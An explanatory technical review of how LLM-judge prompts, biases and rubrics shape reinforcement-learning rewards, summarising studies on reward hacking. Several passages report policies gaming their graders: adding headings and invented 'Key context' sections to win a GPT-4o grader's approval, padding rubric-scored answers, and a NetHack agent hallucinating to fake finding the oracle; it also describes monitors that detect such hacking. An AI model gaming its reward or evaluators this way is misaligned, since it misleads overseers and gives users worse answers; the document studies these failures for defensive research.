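Even a one-point change in score, the usual size in JudgeSense, can reverse the effect of training on an essay. If a rewording raises essay B's score from 6 to 7 and leaves the other essays' scores unchanged, B's advantage goes from −0.45 to 0.23, and training makes B more likely instead of less likely.

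*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) has a case like the table's last row, where all the scores are equal. Its reward combines a judge's score with whether a plan succeeds when another model carries it out. If the judge gives every attempt at a problem the same score, GRPO ranks the attempts by success alone, and the compute used to run the judge is wasted. If a prompt leads the judge to give most answers full marks, it can therefore waste much of a run.

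### Why consistent errors matter more than random ones

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's scores can contain both noise, which varies randomly each time, and bias, which depends on features of the answer, such as its length or headings, and shifts the score in the same direction each time. Suppose a judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and it also gives essays with headings 0.2 points too many. In a single score, the noise is usually much larger than the bias. But averaging n independent errors reduces the noise in proportion to 1/√n, so over 10,000 essays with headings it falls to about 0.01 points, while the bias stays at 0.2. Each training batch makes headings slightly more common,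 and these increases accumulate.

Once every essay in a group has headings, the bonus cancels out, but by then the policy has learned to use them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how traits pass from a judge to a policy through scores, reports a similar pattern. In 16 of 46 set-ups, the reward stopped giving a training signal before step 68 because the policy's answers had become too alike. Most of the transfer had already occurred by then, and it persisted.

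Noise still slows training, although the updates point in the right direction on average. Noise widens the spread of scores within a group, and GRPO divides by that spread. If the four essays have true scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the judge adds random errors of about 1 point, the spread grows from 1.12 to roughly 1.5, and the part of each advantage that reflects real quality shrinks by a quarter.

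The judge prompt normally stays fixed during a run, so any effect its wording has on the scores of a certain kind of answer recurs in every batch. This holds even though the effects can look like noise, as in the scattered score changes that Subasic and colleagues found.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Nobody can observe the three parts separately in an ordinary judge, because true quality is unknown and many biases overlap. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they introduce a single bias and track it. It uses two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One gives the clean reward, a score from 0 to 1 for each answer based on a rubric. The other is prompted to look for one feature and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The policy's reward is the clean score plus half of the second judge's score.

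The team planted four biases, one per run, favoring certain words, warm closing phrases, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on two datasets. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench consists of medical conversations.

In six of the eight runs, the policy's reward kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell. Wang and colleagues define the start of hacking as the first step where the bonus has caused a clear gap between the two scores and the planted feature has become common among the top-scoring answers. Because any cutoff is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cutoffs and used the most frequent result.

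| Dataset | Planted bias | Step at which hacking began | Range across cutoffs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

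The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a successful answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones praised themselves, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio 0.53. Within each dataset, hacking tended to start earlier for features with higher odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, rewarding those answers also makes the feature more common, and the policy soon receives the bonus regularly. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so the clean reward slowed its spread.

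Only six runs support this explanation, and the pattern is less consistent when the size of the bonus changes. The team repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1 instead of 0.5. At both sizes, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), but hacking began more than 180 steps later on VerInstruct.

How hard a feature is to produce also seems to matter. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format also spread slowly after hacking began, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the top-scoring answers, whatever the bonus.

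No hacking occurred in the other two runs, which used the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in those settings for the policy to come across them, and that longer training might have changed this. A judge can therefore have a bias worth half the maximum clean score without the policy exploiting it during a run.

Where hacking occurred, the policies scored lower on benchmarks than those trained with the clean reward alone. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training on VerInstruct with the clean reward. It scored 27.3 when the reward had a planted bias for words or format, and 23.7 when the bias was for self-praise. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the clean reward, but only to 44.4 with the word bias and 43.2 with the tone bias, and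 it fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. The word and tone runs ended slightly above where they started, so they wouldn't count as hacking under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

The damage could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers to varied requests, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores for some of the same features. Their own clean reward also comes from an LLM judge, so two of them scored a sample of answers by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095.

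The team then built an agent to detect hacking from a training log, using an LLM with tools for reading the log and running calculations. It has access to the tasks, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a feature that has changed, counts how often it appears at various steps, and searches more closely where the count rises. With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, it located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents per run. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time flagged no hacking in three of the six runs.

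The agent works after the fact. The test covered only runs in which hacking had occurred, so the agent's false alarm rate is unknown. It was better at finding when hacking began than at identifying the cause. One version mislabeled the self-praise on HealthBench as a format template, which would lead a developer to fix the wrong part of the judge prompt.

### A grading prompt exploited through formatting

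*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports a bias that nobody had introduced on purpose. Su trained four models on each of four task mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. For factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, GPT-4o set the reward by comparing the policy's answer with the correct one. GPT-4o used the long prompt that OpenAI had written to grade SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. The prompt included worked examples for each grade and rules for special cases such as typos and hedged answers.

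Nothing unusual happened in 15 of the 16 runs. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone and made little progress for about 400 steps. Then the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped to about 95%, both on HotpotQA and on SimpleQA, which Su had kept out of training. Training on HotpotQA wouldn't teach a small model the answers to SimpleQA questions. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. For the untrained model, GPT-4o accepted 5.3%, and 8.0% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% in the training curves.

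The policy had changed its style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section, and it used more bullet points and bold text. Su ran the judge five times on the same SimpleQA answers, and it accepted 32% to 34% each time. At least 95% of the answers got the same grade in all five runs, so the judge's mistakes came from bias, not noise. The judge had the correct answer in its prompt when it made these mistakes, so a reference answer doesn't rule out this kind of exploitation.

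To test whether formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, and then graded them again. The untrained model's share of accepted answers rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. Results for the exploiting policy were mixed. Its share fell from 50.7% to 46.7% on HotpotQA, as expected if its own style already suited the judge, but rose from 31.3% to 41.3% on SimpleQA. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the untrained model gained even more and the exploiting policy lost a little on both datasets. One weakness of the test is that a reformatting model that knows the right answer might add it, and Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference.

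Su then replaced the grading prompt with a five-line one that asks whether the predicted answer means the same as the correct one and allows only the replies "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT". Su has since trained many more models without seeing the problem again.

This doesn't prove that short prompts are safer. Only one run of 16 failed with the long prompt, and four of the 16 used math tasks alone, so at most 12 trained against this judge. If the long prompt fails in one run in 12, another 12 runs with it would all go well about 35% of the time. That probability would drop below 5% only with 35 runs. Su also lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0, the limit on the judge's reply from 10 tokens to 4, and the number of possible grades from three to two. Any of these changes might have helped, and Su doesn't report repeating the failed run with only the prompt changed.

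### Which of the judge's errors the policy inherits

In CHERRL and in Su's case, the policy learned a feature it could add to almost any answer. Judges also make mistakes about particular answers and subjects. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to find out which of these mistakes affect a policy's behavior on new questions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The graders included an answer key, LLM judges that were about the size of the model being trained and saw no reference answer, and artificial graders with errors the researchers added by hand. For each kind of error, they divided its effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions. A ratio of 0 means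 the error had no influence beyond the questions where it occurred.

| Error | Transfer to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers that follow no pattern | 0.01 |
| Accepting wrong answers that only one judge accepts | 0.09 |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

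For the errors with no pattern, a formula selected 35% of wrong answers to reward. The selection looked random, but the same answer always got the same verdict. The policy memorized these errors, and after training the grader rewarded about 84% of its wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions the grader rewarded 35% to 36% of wrong answers, no more than expected by chance. So even a perfectly consistent error spreads to new questions only if it follows something that the policy can recognize in a question or an answer.

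Training on correct verdicts about single answers helped just as little on new questions. Even when the grader had the right answers, training improved only about one answer in a hundred.

In one case, a stricter judge taught Llama to say "I don't know" when asked for capitals of former states that it knew. At its default setting, the judge accepted most answers, including many wrong ones, and Llama never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance made the judge stricter by raising the probability it had to assign to "correct" before an answer counted, until it accepted about 35% of the untrained Llama's answers. The threshold was then above 0.98, so the judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer it gave a probability of 0.96. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers.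 Yue and Vance then tested Llama on 187 other capitals of former states that it had known before training, none of them in the training set. It said "I don't know" to 98% of them, but still answered questions about present-day countries. When the words "I don't know" were blocked, Llama gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it still knew most of them.

They confirmed the cause by setting the verdicts on the 12 answers by hand and leaving the grader's other errors in place. In one experiment, with a grader about as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" would not have revealed the problem. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges were uncertain about the same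 answers.

In one side experiment, researchers told a judge to say yes only if the answer "is fully correct and you are certain of it". The judge rejected 10.4% of correct answers from the Qwen policy and 12.6% from the Llama policy, compared with 8.9% and 11.2% under the ordinary prompt. Raising the probability required for a yes to its strictest level made the judge reject about half of the correct answers. Stricter wording may therefore do little to make a judge stricter, although the experiment tested only one rewording on one judge.

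These results all come from questions with answers of a few words. Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to open-ended requests that a model might refuse, but they could not test the idea because the judges' mistaken rejections of those responses didn't cluster in particular categories. Essays give a policy far more features to learn, and length, the only feature of form in the table, transferred strongly.

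### Experiments that change only the judge prompt

The direct way to measure how wording affects training is to train several policies, changing only the judge prompt. Few researchers have done this, and most of those who have also changed the prompt's structure or content.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording once, in an appendix to their work on AI feedback. They trained two summarization policies on preferences from the same judge, using a different judge prompt for each. One prompt asked which summary was better. The other defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked the judge to give reasons before choosing. The judge agreed with people 76.1% of the time under the short prompt and 78.0% under the detailed one. Although this difference was small, human raters preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after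 a correction for length. Lee and colleagues call the study limited and don't generalize from it.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judge prompts more systematically. They used GRPO to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the researchers changed one part of the judge's instructions at a time. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained policies. For each change, the researchers made 16 comparisons, one for every combination of two policies, two judges and four test sets.

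Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 led to better policies than marking it true or false in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence, since 16 coin tosses produce at least 10 heads 23% of the time, but with the stronger of the two judges the 0-to-10 scale did better in seven of eight. Giving the verdict before the explanation worked at least as well as explaining first or not explaining at all in 12 of 16 comparisons. The benefit was greatest with the weaker judge, perhaps because its faulty explanations led to wrong verdicts. Lee and colleagues had found that asking the judge to explain first made it agree with people more often, so the best order may depend on the judge. Checking all the criteria in one call is cheaper than using separate calls, but it led to better policies in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

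The 0-to-10 scale reduced ties between answers in every setting, which may be why it helped. But in one medical setting, telling the judge to leave out its explanation raised the share of groups with identical rewards from 6% to 39%. The policy's test scores barely changed, apparently because the remaining groups provided enough training signal.

The more accurate judge did not always produce the better policy. The stronger judge agreed less with reference labels when it used the 0-to-10 scale, but the policies trained with that scale still usually did better. The two formats require somewhat different measures of agreement. Zhang and colleagues also wrote strict and lenient versions of their prompts, which differ in one instruction about how much evidence to require. They compared the verdicts from these versions but did not train policies with them.

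*Motif* (2023) reports the clearest test of paraphrasing a judge prompt. The policy was an agent that plays NetHack, a game in which a character explores a dungeon, rather than a language model. Llama 2 compared pairs of messages from the game and chose the more promising one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent received its reward in addition to the game's own. One task was to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With the default judge prompt, the agent almost never left the first level. It learned to kill a certain monster and eat the body, which made it hallucinate. It then stayed near another monster until that monster looked like the oracle, which the game counted as success.

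The researchers then reworded the judge prompt, keeping the meaning very similar, and the agent trained with the new prompt learned to go down into the dungeon and find the real oracle. On a second task, getting a high score, the same rewording made no significant difference. A paraphrase can therefore determine whether a policy hacks its reward, but the evidence is a single rewording that had a visible effect on one task. The loophole was in the game's test for success, and the judge's preferences only affected whether the agent learned to exploit it.

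Deliberate changes to the prompt's content had more predictable effects. Adding the instruction "Prefer agents that maximize their gold" led the agent to collect about twice as much gold, and adding an instruction that favored combat led to two and a half times as many kills.

Other comparisons, such as those between a rubric and a plain rating, change more of the set-up. The study of Meta Policy Optimization, a method that rewrites the judge prompt during training, includes runs with various fixed prompts. Any such comparison also needs repeated runs with the same prompt, just as JudgeSense needs repeat agreement, to show how much results vary when the wording stays the same. When Yue and Vance trained Llama five times with the same judge at the same moderate strictness, it refused between 10% and 68% of known former-state capitals, depending on the run. If two single runs with different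 wordings had produced those figures, the wording would have looked like the cause.

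## Do hand-written rubrics make the reward more reliable?

A plain rating prompt leaves the judge to decide what makes an answer good. A rubric replaces the single rating with many narrow questions, such as whether a medical answer includes a dose. These should leave less to interpretation, and a mistake on one affects only part of the reward.

Writing rubrics by hand is slow and expensive. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Most researchers who train with rubrics therefore have a language model write them, so there is much less evidence about hand-written rubrics than about rubrics in general.

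### From criteria to a reward

The usual reward is a weighted average, as in the example of the essay on banning cars:

R = Σ w·s / Σ w

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and s is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not.

The four criteria below are slightly shortened from the training data for *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They are for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 mEq. The two sample answers are invented.

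| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids overcorrecting | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains what the base deficit indicates | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

Answer A scores 1.7 out of 3.0, or 0.57. Answer B scores 2.0 out of 3.0, or 0.67, although it doesn't state how much to give. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, training would reinforce B.

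Gunjal and colleagues call this weighted average explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge instead receives the whole list with its labels and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. That rating may then reflect that B lacks the one thing the doctor asked for. But the developer can no longer see which criteria produced the rating, and their balance again depends on the judge.

### Rubrics compared with plain ratings

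Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from those references and o3-mini wrote the science ones, with 7.5 criteria per question on average. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the same judge rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

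Whole-list scoring gave the best results overall, with relative gains over the plain rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as conciseness and freedom from factual errors, did worse than lists written for each question.

A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. HealthBench includes rubrics written by physicians, so the team could compare them with rubrics written by a model. The three rubric runs in the table all used whole-list scoring.

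| What the judge saw in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped almost as much as a rubric written without a reference. Turning the reference into a list of criteria added another 4 points. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the model's best rubrics, so writing them by hand had no visible advantage here.

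HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, which favors a policy that has learned to satisfy lists of criteria. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged the policies during training and also graded them afterward, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's consistent errors would be scored as improved. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but doesn't depend on a judge's rating of quality.

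Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the policy scored 22.0% when trained with plain ratings and 26.7% with rubrics. The score went from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank only from 3.4 points to 2.9.

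### When the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet

A later paper from an overlapping team at Scale AI, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), examines how longer training affects such rewards. The team took medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a large model-generated collection, and compared candidate training judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on single criteria, and how often it credited a criterion that the panel rejected, both as shares of all verdicts.

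| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: wrong credit | Science: agreement | Science: wrong credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Narrow questions don't make every judge reliable. The weaker judges erred mostly by giving too much credit, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors.

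Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they measured the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. Against the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Against the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

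As in CHERRL, the training reward kept rising after quality had stopped improving. The HealthBench score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

Because the panel of models can be wrong, the team also compared all the judges with human experts on answers from older GPT-4 models. On macro-F1, which weighs passes and fails equally, gpt-oss-120b and the panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medical answers and 75 on science answers. Although GPT-4o-mini trailed gpt-oss-120b by only four to six points on this fixed set of answers, the policy exploited it more and more and largely failed to exploit gpt-oss-120b.

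The researchers sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some, as it would if an answer gave the 150 mEq dose but not the four-hour period. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake occurred even though the judge prompt included an instruction to return "true" only if an answer met every part of a criterion. Better wording may still reduce such errors.

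The team also found a way to tell when to stop training without paying for a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, and then measured how much less probable it found those answers when the rubric was absent:

Δ = average log p(answer | question) − average log p(answer | question, rubric)

The average is per token, and a value near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if given the rubric. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The weak judges' scores were still rising when the panel's had begun to fall.

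### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric omits what is wrong with it. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this problem in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% without it.

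When the trained policy's answers were rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric, only completeness improved, from 4.56 to 5.63. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that an answer met by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% was on criteria it met by avoiding something, such as an error or an invented detail. An author who can list the facts an answer should include still can't list all the ways it might mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and the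 team trained only one policy in each setting and didn't test whether adding more "avoids" criteria would have helped.

The rubrics that physicians wrote by hand for HealthBench are somewhat more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. But the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases, so this doesn't show what training on HealthBench's rubrics would have done.

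The rubric-free verdict also depends on its prompt, which listed conciseness as one of five qualities to rate and included an instruction to put a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. Someone who values completeness more would have worded it differently. The choice of judge can matter even more. In a similar comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges working without a rubric compared answers from a trained and an untrained policy. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. On science questions, the figures were 1% and 90%.

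### Why a sum of criteria rewards padding

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to the weighted sum rather than the criteria. Under a sum, an answer that misses the critical decision can make up the lost points with easier material, as answer B did in the bicarbonate example. One trained policy responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

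The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

The proposed remedy, protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the bicarbonate example, one group might contain the dose and the reason for it (weight 1.7), and the other the formula and the meaning of the base deficit (weight 1.3). Answer A would then earn 1.7/3.0, or 0.57, and answer B 1.3/3.0, or 0.43, so the answer that names the dose would score higher. These scores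 depend on the grouping, since A would earn nothing if the formula and the dose were in the same group.

This changes how much each improvement raises the expected reward. For example, a group might have three equally weighted criteria that an answer meets independently of each other. If the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, getting better at the third raises the expected reward 2.4 times as much as under a plain sum (3 × 0.9²). If it meets each of them only 10% of the time, the same improvement raises it just 0.03 times as much, so meeting one criterion in isolation adds almost nothing. A model also adds a failure clause to each group, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

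The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader for both. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
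|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers alone barely helped, but grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 points. Removing the failure clauses from the full method lowered the score by 2.3 points. On these figures, the way the criteria were combined did more harm than the lack of prohibitions, which Mahmoud and colleagues emphasize. Even the best method left appropriateness 17 points below that of the untrained model. The groups' weights are still added together, so padding an answer still raises the reward, and answers remained about three times as long as before training.

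Whole-list scoring, which requires no regrouping, did as well as protocol-level rubrics in medicine, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the full method. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

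A criterion's weight in a sum also doesn't fully determine its influence on the reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how much higher a judge scores answers that meet a criterion than answers that don't. If the judge separates the two sharply on one criterion and hardly at all on another, the first has more influence even when both have the same weight. For one 7-billion-parameter judge with yes-or-no verdicts, the difference averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. Equalizing the difference across criteria reduced the share of groups that the judge's continuous scores ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the correction magnified noise on criteria that the judge could barely assess. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers worked better.

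### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content. Its remedy is to remove a new random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

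The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600 on two sets of questions outside the training data.

| Policy | Medical: none dropped | 30% | 50% | Science: none dropped | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
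| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline in gold score. In most settings, the best gold score during training was about the same with and without it. On science questions, all three 8B runs peaked near step 200, and the gold score then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who can afford a gold judge and stops training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout, which is more useful to someone who doesn't know when to stop. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

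If two criteria cover the same thing, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar text and dropped them together, which raised gold scores further for every model size. With a drop probability of 60%, however, the 8B medical policy scored slightly below the one trained on the full rubric. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most also did harm, perhaps because this concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

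### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training begins. In one of their examples, a model-written rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

Their system, RubricArmor, tries to produce such answers. An attacking model writes an answer that should satisfy the rubric despite a serious defect. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers quality. A repairing model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early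 if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

The team tested the rubrics by using them to score pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, and repaired ones 77.1%. When the attacker only described a possible defect, without writing an answer that had it, repair raised accuracy to only 71.7%. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria.

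The team then trained three small policies on 2,000 user requests, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The size of the advantage varied. On AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to everyday requests, Qwen2.5-3B had a length-corrected win rate of 24.3% with repaired rubrics and 18.2% with unrepaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 41.7% with unrepaired ones. These scores were measured after training, and no gold judge tracked the policy along the way, so they are only indirect evidence that the repaired rubrics resist exploitation. An attacking model may also miss shortcuts that a policy finds over hundreds of steps. The repaired rubrics stay fixed during the run, while some other methods revise the criteria as the policy changes.

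### Checking criteria with code

A program, rather than a judge, can check whether an answer gives the correct time, number or position of an object in an image. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks in RLR³, a method for models that answer questions about images. For criteria that code can check, a language model only finds the relevant value in the answer, and a program scores it. A judge scores the other criteria. In the data for the judge, about 61% of the criteria were suitable for code.

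RLR³ withholds the correct value from the model that extracts values, since the model might copy it instead of reading the answer. It also withholds the image from both the extractor and the judge, because they might solve the problem themselves and credit the policy for it. RLR³ labels criteria as essential or additional, and an answer that fails one essential criterion gets a reward of zero, however well it does on the others.

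The team at Huawei compared RLR³ with training that rewards only a checkable final answer. A 30-billion-parameter model's average score on 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 76.4 and 77.4 with final-answer rewards, depending on the training data, and to between 77.7 and 78.2 with RLR³. For both methods, the team reported whichever saved version of the model did best on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the trained scores somewhat.

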